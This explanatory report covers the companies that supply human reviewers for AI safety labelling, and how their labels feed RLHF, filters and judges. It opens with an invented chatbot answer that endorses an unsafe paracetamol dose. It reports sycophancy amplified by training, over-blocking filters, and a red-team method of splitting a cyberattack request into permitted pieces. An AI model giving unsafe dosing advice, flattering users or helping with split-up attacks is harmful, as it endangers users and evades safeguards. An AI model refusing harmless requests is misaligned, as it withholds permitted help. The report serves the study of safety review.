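# Crowd and expert labelling services for the safety review of AI outputs

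## What do human reviewers do in a safety review?

In a human safety review, people read what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has written and judge whether it could do harm. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Without further training, such a model tends to reproduce whatever its source texts contained, including dangerous advice. Developers therefore train it again on judged examples, put filters around it and test it before release. Each of these steps requires human judgements, many of which developers buy from labelling services, the companies and marketplaces that supply people to label, rate or write data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the work the company buys from such platforms as "preference selection,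 safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

In an invented example, a man with toothache tells a chatbot that he has swallowed six 500-milligram paracetamol tablets since the morning, and asks whether he can take four more before bed. The chatbot says he can if he eats something first. The leaflet in his packet sets a limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, and four more tablets would bring his total from 3 grams to 5. The developer sends this exchange to a labelling service, where a reviewer reads it alongside a page of instructions and enters a label. A label is a judgement in a fixed form, such as "unsafe" or "1 out of 5", that a computer can count. Its meaning depends on the task.

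### The review tasks

The simplest task is to mark an answer safe or unsafe under a safety policy, the written rules that define which model outputs count as harmful or unacceptable. For example, a policy might forbid advice to exceed the dose on a medicine's packaging, and the reviewer would have to find that rule and see that it applies to the answer. In some projects, reviewers also rate how safe the answer is. The reviewers in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a scale from 0 (completely unsafe) to 5 (no safety concerns whatsoever).

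Even a yes-or-no label can be wrong in ways that are hard to see afterwards. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels to infer the policy that person was in effect applying. Some reviewers marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the model's reply. A reviewer with this habit would correctly mark the toothache exchange unsafe, but would also mark it unsafe if the reply had told the man to stop.

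In a comparison task, the reviewer sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If a second answer told the man that he had 1 gram (two tablets) left for the day and should ring a dentist, nearly everyone would prefer it to the first. The choice would be harder if the second answer flatly refused to discuss medicines. Comparisons spare the reviewer from having to use a scale consistently, but they record only which answer is better, so one is marked as better even when both are dangerous.

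A rubric keeps more of the detail. It is a list of separate criteria, often weighted, against which the reviewer grades an answer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians use a rubric with five headings: whether the chatbot detects a possible risk of suicide, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and stays within the limits of an AI. The clinicians rated each heading as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The most severe fault under a heading set its rating, so useful advice could not make up for a missing crisis line. For the toothache answer, the criteria might be whether it adds up the tablets, states the daily limit and suggests a dentist, and the developer would learn from the grades which part to repair.

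Reviewers also write example answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the company's mental health work. Some wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate, while others rated the safety of answers, analysed them or advised on the approach. People now do less of this writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises, judges that strong models now write better examples at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

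Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find and fix the fault. A red teamer would ask the toothache question again as a nurse or a novelist, or split it into two requests. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Anthropic reports that the firm got no working attack from that model alone. In ten of the eleven suspected breaks, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy allowed individually, so a reviewer who saw any one answer alone could have correctly marked it safe. In four of those ten, the testers did reach a working attack with a weaker model's help.

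### Where the labels go

If the reviewer misses the arithmetic and marks the toothache answer safe, the harm depends on where the developer uses the label.

Much of the demand comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's preferences. Lambert sets it out in three steps. The developer trains a model that can follow a user's questions. It then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, a second model that gives any answer a score for how well people would like it. Finally it adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a and b are the scores of answers A and B:

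P(reviewers choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If reviewers choose answer A over answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model ends up scoring A about 1 point higher. The label on the toothache answer also affects the scores of similar answers. *CleanRM* (2026) describes how wrong preferences pass through the reward model into the model trained with it.

Random labelling errors do limited damage. If 90% of reviewers prefer the correct answer and half of their labels are then replaced at random, the correct answer still gets 70% of the labels on average. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomizing half the training labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757, where guessing would give 0.5. Systematic shifts in the ratings had little effect, with accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846.

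A bias towards one kind of answer is more serious. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In its idealised account, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average multiplier than the others. If the chatbot has only two possible answers for the man with toothache, it might give the agreeable, wrong one 20% of the time before this training. If reviewers prefer that answer in 73 comparisons out of 100, its share rises to about 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. More labels from the same reviewers would make the estimated score more precise without correcting the bias.

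The share of preference labels that are wrong is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 1.44%, 38.97% and 47.77% in three public datasets. Careless mistakes alone can hardly explain shares close to half, and the noisy labels probably include many on questions where people want different things.

Developers also use reviewers' labels to train safety filters, which read a question or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama Guard as an example of a filter that learns from human labels of safe and unsafe content. Labelling mistakes can teach a filter to let harmful content through for every user who asks something similar, or to block correct answers to harmless questions. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity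 filters for Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests. It deliberately accepted this because the model is more capable in that field.

Developers use labels from a pre-release test to assess the model rather than to change it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without the standing instructions used in the company's chat product, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, similar to the toothache example, the model withheld the injection dose the user wanted but gave specific details on how to inject more safely. The company's grading, which it describes as deliberately conservative, flagged many such answers for their procedural detail even when they discouraged drug use. The gap between the models was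 1.67 percentage points, so more lenient grading of two answers in every hundred would have closed it.

Finally, human reviewers check LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, by using human labels as the standard. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people rechecked 152 answers, half of which a judge had marked safe and half unsafe. They relabelled 11.33% of the "unsafe" ones as safe, which suggests that the judge was stricter than they were. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations and compared a judge's ratings with the majority view. If the clinicians share a blind spot, the developer may approve a judge that has it too, and the judge will repeat the mistake in every later test, where there are too many answers for anyone to reread.

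### Crowd reviewers and expert reviewers

A crowd reviewer does short paid tasks without proof of professional training in the subject. An expert reviewer, such as a physician or a lawyer, is chosen for a checked qualification or work record in the subject. Either could catch the error in the toothache answer if they had the leaflet and did the sum carefully. A pharmacist would also think to ask about the man's liver and how much he drinks.

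Experts differ from crowd workers in having proof of their knowledge of a particular subject, but many reviewers fall between the two groups. The four reviewers for *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* had two to three years' experience of AI safety evaluation. These trained generalists probably knew the rating scales and common mistakes better than a doctor new to the work would, but nothing in that experience qualified them to judge a drug dose. A pharmacy student has some of the relevant knowledge but no licence. Crowd workers may also be selected for their skill or judgement without needing a diploma, which blurs the distinction further. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, and that Anthropic in 2022 chose crowd workers mainly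 for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

Licensed reviewers also differ from one another. Bentley and colleagues used six licensed clinicians with between 8 and 21 years of experience: two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists. To compare a single "expert" rating with the majority view, they used the psychologist's. A licence also covers only a particular field, so the same psychologist's knowledge would be closer to a crowd worker's on a question about a child's antibiotics.

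### Facts, rules and values

A reviewer may have to check a fact, apply a rule or make a value judgement, and the toothache answer can call for any of these. The reviewer may need to check whether four more tablets take the man past 4 grams. They may also need to decide whether the answer breaks the developer's policy, and if it does, they should report that even if they think the policy is foolish. Finally, they may need to make a value judgement about whether a chatbot should advise on doses at all or send the man to a pharmacist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about cautious answers, which people may prefer where safety is at stake but dislike in casual conversation.

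Coyne draws a related distinction between reviewers who give evidence, reviewers who apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and reviewers who exercise some authority of their own as representatives of the public. These roles match fact, rule and value only loosely, since evidence can also concern what a community believes, but the same practical consequence follows. Designers can overrule a reviewer who was asked to apply their judgement and got it wrong, but they are less free to do so if they asked for independent evidence or a decision.

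The wording of the question determines which role the reviewer takes. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with asking whether an output is true, given what the reviewer knows, or whether the system should be able to produce it. Many real instructions don't specify the reviewer's role. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that sentence doesn't specify whose idea of harm they should use. Coyne suspects that such gaps partly explain why reviewers so often disagree.

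An experiment shows that asking people to report an item's features, rather than judge whether it breaks a rule, changes the labels. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) recruited people on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace for short paid tasks that Amazon ran until 30 September 2026. They invented four codes, for office clothing, school meals, pets in flats and online comments, and collected labels on 2,000 items for each. For each item, 20 people only reported whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content, and the researchers worked out from the replies whether the item broke the code. Another 20 read the code and judged the item directly. The feature reports produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the first group what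 the features were for did not remove the gap. Models trained on the feature reports also found more violations than human judges did.

Labels differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments, the setting nearest to chatbot answers, or about 10% once the first group knew the context, so the effect on safety labels may be modest. Still, if a developer asks reviewers only whether an answer mentions a dose, then uses a formula to decide whether the answer is a violation, its filter will block both the good toothache answer and the bad one.

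When two reviewers disagree, the remedy depends on why they disagree. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes: mistakes in carrying out the task, which call for training and quality control; unclear policy, which calls for better drafting; and differing values, which call for deliberation. Some of the reviewers they studied marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, and the policy did not say whether changing the subject was enough. They admit that unclear policy and differing values often overlap, because clarifying a vague rule requires a choice of values.

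Professional training does not remove the need for such choices. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to mental health questions using the same rubric, and the three disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to settled clinical outlooks: one psychiatrist prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the patient engaged, and the third gave weight to the patient's culture. A fourth psychiatrist would have either shared one of these outlooks or added another, and the developer would still have had to decide which outlook its rubric should follow.

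## How are the labelling companies organised?

A developer that needs a thousand answers reviewed, like the toothache one, can buy the reviews in three ways. It can post short tasks on an open marketplace, where any eligible worker can take them. It can hire a managed workforce from a company that recruits, trains and supervises the reviewers. Or it can ask an expert network to find people from a particular profession and put them on a project. Companies mix these forms, so the table shows the usual arrangement.

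| | Open marketplace | Managed workforce | Expert network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mechanical Turk, Prolific | Scale AI | Mercor |
| Who recruits? | Workers sign up, and the customer sets conditions for each task | The company | The company, by CV and interview |
| Who writes the instructions? | The customer | The company, from the customer's requirements | The company and the customer; contractors often write the rubrics |
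| Who checks the work? | The customer | The company's reviewers, then the customer | Other contractors and project managers, then the customer |
| Who pays the reviewers? | The customer, through the marketplace | The company, out of the customer's fee | The company, out of the customer's fee |
| Who answers for errors? | The customer, who can refuse to pay for bad work | The company, as far as its contract with the customer goes | The company, as far as its contract with the customer goes |

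The man with toothache has no contract with any of these companies. If a reviewer approves the dangerous answer and the man follows it, he would normally have to complain to the developer.

### Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 for small jobs that were easy for people but hard for computers. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) lists labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys among these jobs, most of which paid a few cents each. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but when the company announced the closure, it did not say how many were still active.

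The customer, whom Amazon called a requester, did most of the organising. To have the toothache exchange reviewed, a developer would have written the instructions and the possible answers, set a price, decided how many workers should label each exchange and usually paid in advance. Requesters could also set qualifications that workers had to meet before taking a task, such as living in a certain country or passing a test. For some jobs they accepted only "Masters", a group of workers that Amazon selected based on their record. Workers then competed for the tasks. The requester either approved each label, which released the payment, or rejected it and paid nothing. If the requester did neither within 30 days, the system approved the work automatically.

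Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* described the site as a venue and disclaimed Amazon's responsibility for screening workers, for the quality of tasks and for settling disputes. Requesters had to promise not to reject work "without good cause". Workers could report requesters who broke this promise, but Amazon accepted no duty to resolve the dispute. The requester owned the work as soon as the worker had done it, even before paying for it.

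*Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) describes how a requester could reject a batch of labels, keep them and pay nothing. Lilly Irani, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, co-founded Turkopticon in 2009 as a tool for workers to review requesters. It later became a campaign group run by the workers. Irani is thus a party to the dispute with Amazon, but she has also had fifteen years of close contact with the workers.

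Rejection also lowered a worker's approval rate, the percentage of their tasks that requesters had accepted. Requesters used this rate to decide who could take their tasks. Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia, once did about 80 tasks for one requester and later found that the requester had rejected them all. Eighty rejections would leave someone with 100,000 approved tasks at 99.9%, but would lower the rate of a newcomer with 200 approved tasks to 71%. To get back to 95%, the newcomer would need 1,320 more approvals with no rejections, many of them on the worst-paid tasks, which were often the only ones open to people with low rates.

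In 2021 Turkopticon petitioned Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, and suggested a limit of ten a day. Under that rule, the same newcomer's approval rate would have fallen only to about 95.2%. The petitioners accepted that some workers did bad work, so they did not want to abolish rejection. Amazon's staff met the organisers over three years but made no commitment.

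The following year, a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. The unpaid wages came to about $700, so the damage to their approval rates probably mattered more to most of the workers. According to Turkopticon, Amazon's representatives agreed that the rejections were unfair and that the requester had made a coding error, but Amazon refused to compensate anyone. A developer that later used approval rates to find careful reviewers would have excluded some of these workers because of the requester's mistake.

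### The end of Mechanical Turk

On 30 July 2026 Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers. It told existing users in a banner on the site that the change would not affect them, and The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported that the service would continue without new features. Less than four weeks later, Amazon announced that it would shut the marketplace down on 30 September, which gave customers about five weeks to move. In its closure notice, the company gave no reason beyond "an assessment" of its services.

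Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject finished tasks, after which Amazon would approve the rest automatically. Requesters can see their transaction histories until 28 January 2027, so a developer that may later have to show where its old safety labels came from should save these records before then. Because of the closure, Mechanical Turk workers are also no longer available through Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth, which is used to build labelled datasets, or Augmented AI, which is used to send a model's outputs to people for review.

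Amazon named no official replacement. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) mentions Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as alternatives, but they would replace different parts of Mechanical Turk. Prolific is the most similar. It began in Britain in 2014 to help academics find people for their studies, and its customers still write their own tasks and select participants by traits such as age, country or language. If a developer wants to know whether ordinary people think a chatbot should advise on doses at all, it could move that question to Prolific with few changes.

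Scale AI and Mercor take over more of the work and suit larger projects. Mechanical Turk had no minimum project size, so it was useful to a university group with a few hundred dollars or a company trying out new instructions. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser, said after the announcement that some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk and were rushing to find another platform. Developers of the most advanced models depended on it less, because many had already turned to specialist companies.

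### Scale AI and other managed workforces

Scale AI, founded in 2016, sells finished labels instead of access to workers. A developer brings its safety policy and a set of model outputs. Scale's staff turn these into a project with instructions and worked examples, recruit contractors, test them and arrange for other people to check their labels. The developer receives the results and may never learn who marked the toothache answer safe. If it finds too many mistakes, it can complain to Scale, which can assign the batch to other reviewers. The developer pays in large part for this convenience, but it has to rely on Scale's account of who did the work and how.

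Scale has recruited many of its contractors under other names. Remotasks, which it launched in 2017, offered short tasks to workers in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Much of the early work involved marking objects in images for self-driving cars. Outlier, which followed in 2023, recruits people, many of them graduates, to write and judge text for chatbots.

Not all of Outlier's recruits count as expert reviewers. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with college degrees, master's degrees or doctorates, according to Josh Dzieza's (2026) report for The Verge and New York Magazine, *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*. For the toothache answer, that total matters less than how many pharmacists Scale can assign to the project that week and how it checked them.

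In 2023 Scale also set up a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), to build tests of AI models and publish rankings of their performance. Scale lists the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, as a partner on its website and describes their joint work as "expert-level evaluations". This research gives Scale experience of safety testing that a recruitment agency would lack. It also creates a conflict of interest, because Scale sells training data to some of the developers whose models it ranks.

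As of late 2026, Scale appears to be moving towards other customers. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta in 2025, when Meta bought a large stake in the company. In July 2026, Scale appointed a new chief executive, Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment as a turn towards business customers. On 3 December, Business Insider reported that Scale had cut jobs in its frontier data team, which helps AI labs, including OpenAI and Google, improve their models. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that dozens of jobs were lost.

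Scale disputes that this is a retreat. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that the company was still investing in the frontier data business and was reorganising the team to serve AI labs and business customers better. Scale also says on its website that it powers "90% of the world's leading generative AI model builders", but does not explain which developers it counts or how much they buy. The same page features a hospital group, an oil company and a US defence office. A developer choosing a supplier for safety review would learn more from the names and experience of the people who will run its project, especially after the December cuts.

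Scale has several competitors. Surge AI, which also supplied people to write and rate chatbot answers in ChatGPT's early years, advertises Supreme Court litigators, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records. Surge can reach such people, but a client can learn little from these examples about who will review an ordinary batch of answers. Another competitor, Handshake, runs a job site for people early in their careers, and in 2025 it began connecting them with AI training work. A poor job market for graduates makes it easier for a labelling service to recruit them. That August, Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%.

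### A worker's path through Mercor

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology firms. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. It now supplies experts who write example answers, design rubrics and grade model outputs.

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this kind of work, most of them under false names because they feared retaliation. One, whom he calls Katya, had been a freelance journalist and then worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the job. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting work from $45 an hour. The advertisement led her to a page where Mercor asked her to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed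 the page.

A few weeks later, still out of work, Katya accepted an invitation to apply. Melvin, a faceless male voice, asked her detailed questions about her CV. Mercor's staff review these interviews, according to Fortune (2026). Some weeks later she received an offer by email. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install software that monitored her computer.

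Mercor added Katya to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, and then a rubric. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya liked the work and the pay, but managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

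Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning. Several days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. Katya had been counting on the money to rent a flat.

Mercor soon offered Katya another project, assessing chatbots' conversations with real users. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. She rated how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The introductory video call began at half past six on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. On this project, managers sometimes announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A third project resembled the first, except that she also had to find questions that the model could not answer. It paid $8 an hour less.

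The second project is the closest to safety review, and it did not require a particular profession. Expert networks hire for both general and specialist work. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes joining one platform as a "generalist" at $52 an hour, a grade she places below "expert" but well above entry level. A developer therefore cannot assume that everyone from an expert network is an expert reviewer in the sense used here. If it needs a pharmacist for the toothache answer, it must ask for one and find out how the company confirmed the licence.

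Secrecy about clients makes some reviews harder. Contracts can forbid workers to name the client, even to colleagues. A reviewer who does not know whether a chatbot is meant for nurses or for children has to guess how much it should say about drug doses, or ask a project manager, who may not know either. Developers have good reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but they could describe the intended users without naming the product.

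Mercor also divides the work so finely that no one may see all of it. Some contractors write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade answers. If the rubric writer forgets to ask whether the chatbot added up the tablets, even a careful grader may give the dangerous toothache answer a high mark, and more graders would repeat the mistake. Someone has to check the rubric itself, preferably a person who knows the subject and has seen some of the answers.

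### Where the money comes from

Mercor has grown quickly on this business. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported in July 2026 that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor told potential investors that its main customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

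Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its contractors, which is about two thirds of the total, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's (2026) summary of the report. For the first half of 2026, that would be roughly $410 million, leaving about $205 million for everything else. If the same split applied to a contractor on $45 an hour, the customer would pay about $67. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

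The company expects this margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, contractors could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar customers spend, compared with about 67 cents now. This need not mean lower hourly pay. Mercor attributes the expected rise to its growth and to changes in what it sells. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which builds simulated workplace software for AI agents to practise in. Mercor can sell access to a simulated office to many customers, but it can usually sell an hour of a lawyer's time only once. Still, the forecast gives the company a reason to replace some human review with products that need less of it.

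Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Foody wants to sell more to ordinary businesses, and the company forecasts that foundation-model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

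For now, Mercor depends on a few large buyers. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026, and by July Dina, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), was describing the breach as the reason Mercor had lost Meta as a client. A developer may also cancel a project because its model has improved or its plans have changed. Because Mercor pays contractors by the hour and doesn't guarantee them any hours, it can pass much of the risk of losing work on to them. Katya, for example, lost her income within days of a decision by a client whose name she never learned.

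The companies' workforce figures need similar care. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network" who are getting paid to train models. Mercor told Fortune that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, and Dzieza reports the company's figure of about 30,000 professionals working on the platform in a week. These figures cover different periods and may all be accurate by some definition. But 30,000 is only 0.6% of five million, so the larger figure is probably the number of people Mercor can recruit from, with far fewer working at any one time.

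### Pay and employment status

Hourly pay on Mechanical Turk depended on how quickly a worker could find and finish tasks. A worker who earned five cents for each 30-second label would make $6 an hour, but only if the next task was always ready and no requester rejected the work. Workers were not paid for time spent searching for tasks, reading instructions or writing to requesters.

Many people treated Mechanical Turk as a job. Krystal Kauffman, who later led Turkopticon's organising, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that she came to it in 2015 after an illness forced her to work from home. She rejects the argument that workers like her freely accepted low pay, because she had no real alternative. Amazon and its supporters have answered that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job. Pawloski, who began working there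 in 2008 and depended on it from 2012, also valued the meaningful income and flexible hours while she cared for her son. Her account is compatible with Kauffman's, since badly paid work can still be the best available to someone.

Contractors on the expert platforms often earn far more per hour, but the hours, and sometimes the rates, do not last. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands rose, the time allowed fell and the pay went down. Fowler wrote in Longreads that she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and the other companies responded similarly. Notice would help workers plan, but those without guaranteed hours would still lose the income.

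Workers are also not paid for the time they spend waiting. Dzieza quotes workers on one project who asked late in the day how long new tasks would last, one of them wanting to know "whether I can sleep or not". When nobody answered, they exchanged advice on staying awake. A person in that position can tell little from a rate of $45 an hour about how much they will earn in a week.

The companies can offer work on these terms because they treat the reviewers as independent contractors. Under Mechanical Turk's agreement, workers had no claim to sick leave, holiday pay or compensation for injury. US law does not give contractors a minimum wage either. Several legal scholars argue that crowd workers should have the protections of employees, but Irani explains that this argument is hard to win for Mechanical Turk because a worker there might serve dozens of requesters in a week, so it was unclear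 who the employer would be. One possible answer was to treat Amazon and the requester as joint employers.

That difficulty is smaller where a single company recruits the worker, sets the pay, monitors the hours and decides who stays on the project. However, contractors at Mercor have no set hours and may work for several platforms, as Fowler did. The outcome may depend on the country. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, agreed in 2024, required member states to introduce rules on employment status and management by algorithm by December 2026. It covers small online tasks. If national authorities decide that some reviewers are employees, it will cost labelling services more to hire people for two days and then dismiss them.

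### Does insecurity make the reviews worse?

Bad working conditions are a concern whether or not they affect the labels. They also matter to a safety team because a tired or anxious reviewer seems more likely to miss the arithmetic in the toothache answer, though the evidence for this comes mainly from workers' descriptions of what they did under pressure.

A man whom Dzieza calls Chris had written for television before he joined Mercor. Software called Insightful recorded his working time to the second, and the company could deduct periods that it classed as unproductive. Chris noticed that colleagues who mentioned on Slack that a difficult task had gone over the time limit were gone the next day. He began turning the software off while he read the instructions so that he would look faster. When he still ran over the limit, he turned it off and finished the task unpaid.

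Chris may well have done careful work in his unpaid time, but hiding that time could indirectly harm later reviews. If enough people hide the time they spend on instructions, a manager looking at the records will conclude that the task takes less time than it does, and may shorten the limit again. New reviewers who keep honest records would then have to hurry or leave. Saving time on instructions is especially bad in safety review because the instructions contain the policy.

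Another worker, an expert in retail, had to write questions that a model would answer wrongly. Mercor cut the time for each question from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help, which the company forbids. Her case shows how a deadline can deprive customers of the independent human judgement they are paying for. It does not show how common this is, since unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Dzieza also did not compare the accuracy of their work with that of people under less pressure.

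The companies told Dzieza that they need the monitoring to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, by which they mean the use of AI. Cheating is a reasonable concern for a business that sells human expertise. But the same software helped managers enforce the time limits that drove the retail expert to use a chatbot. A company could check for AI use and still pay people for reading the instructions.

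High turnover is another possible cause of error. Dzieza reports that Mercor replaces people who cannot meet the new demands with recruits. These recruits have to learn the difficult cases that a reviewer with three weeks' experience of a safety policy already knows, such as what to do when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request but explains too much. But a short project may not need such experience, and some who leave may have been poor reviewers. The effect on quality will depend on how much of the policy a company puts in writing.

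On Mechanical Turk, requesters could refuse to pay people who clicked at random, and the threat of rejection gave workers a reason to read carefully. But workers who thought a requester might reject unusual answers also had a reason to guess what most others would choose. In the toothache case, the one person who did the sum might have kept quiet about the result. Irani's evidence of mass rejections makes that fear understandable, though it does not measure how often the fear changed a label.

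The labelling services are well placed to find out. They could give the same set of model outputs to two randomly chosen groups of equally qualified reviewers, allow one group twice as long and pay both for all their time. If some of the outputs contained known errors, the services could count how many each group missed. Analysing existing work logs would be cheaper but less reliable, because the logs leave out the hours that people like Chris worked with the clock turned off.

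## How are crowd labels checked and combined?

When a developer posts the toothache exchange on a marketplace, the developer knows almost nothing about the people who will read it. Some will do the sum, some will skim the answer, and a few may click at random. The developer therefore filters who can take the task, tests the people who get through, and mixes questions with known answers into their work. It also has several people label each exchange, combines their labels, and stops sending work to people who do badly. Much of the published evidence on these controls comes from Mechanical Turk, but a developer could use most of the controls on Prolific or another marketplace.

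### Entry filters and qualification tests

The marketplace makes the first check. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* (2020) describes checks on US workers' identity documents, and on workers' phone numbers, devices and network locations. These checks protect the voting described below, because five labels from one person with five accounts reflect only one person's judgement.

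The customer then sets its own conditions for workers. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited people to judge computer-written summaries of articles, admitting only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Even so, 62 of the 200 people who took their test failed its attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers. A high approval rate may only mean that earlier requesters rarely rejected work.

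The test began with training, in which workers read examples and restated the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no points, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. The researchers compared these answers with their own. Eight workers made no mistakes and 18 made one. These 26 could go on to rate 40 summaries, which took about an hour, and 12 of them finished.

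The researchers kept 6% of the people they started with, at a total cost of $514, or about $43 for each worker kept. The first test paid $1, which they estimated as $2 an hour, so some careful workers may have avoided it. The longer job mainly tested stamina, and one of the 12 who finished it had submitted most of the tasks in less time than an average person needs to read the article.

### Gold items

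A worker who passes a test may later start rushing. To keep checking, the developer mixes gold items, which are tasks with known answers, into the ordinary work and makes them look like the other tasks.

Suppose a reviewer must get at least eight of ten yes-or-no gold items right. Someone who guesses can produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right, ten have nine right and one has all ten right, so the guesser passes 56 times in 1,024, or about 5% of the time. The same calculation for other reviewers, and for a test twice as long, gives these chances of passing:

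| Reviewer's true accuracy | At least 8 of 10 | At least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 53% | 41% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

Ten gold items are enough to catch most guessers, but they are a poor test of a mediocre reviewer, who passes about half the time. Measuring accuracy precisely takes many more. If a reviewer gets 80 of 100 gold items right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy still runs from about 72% to 88%.

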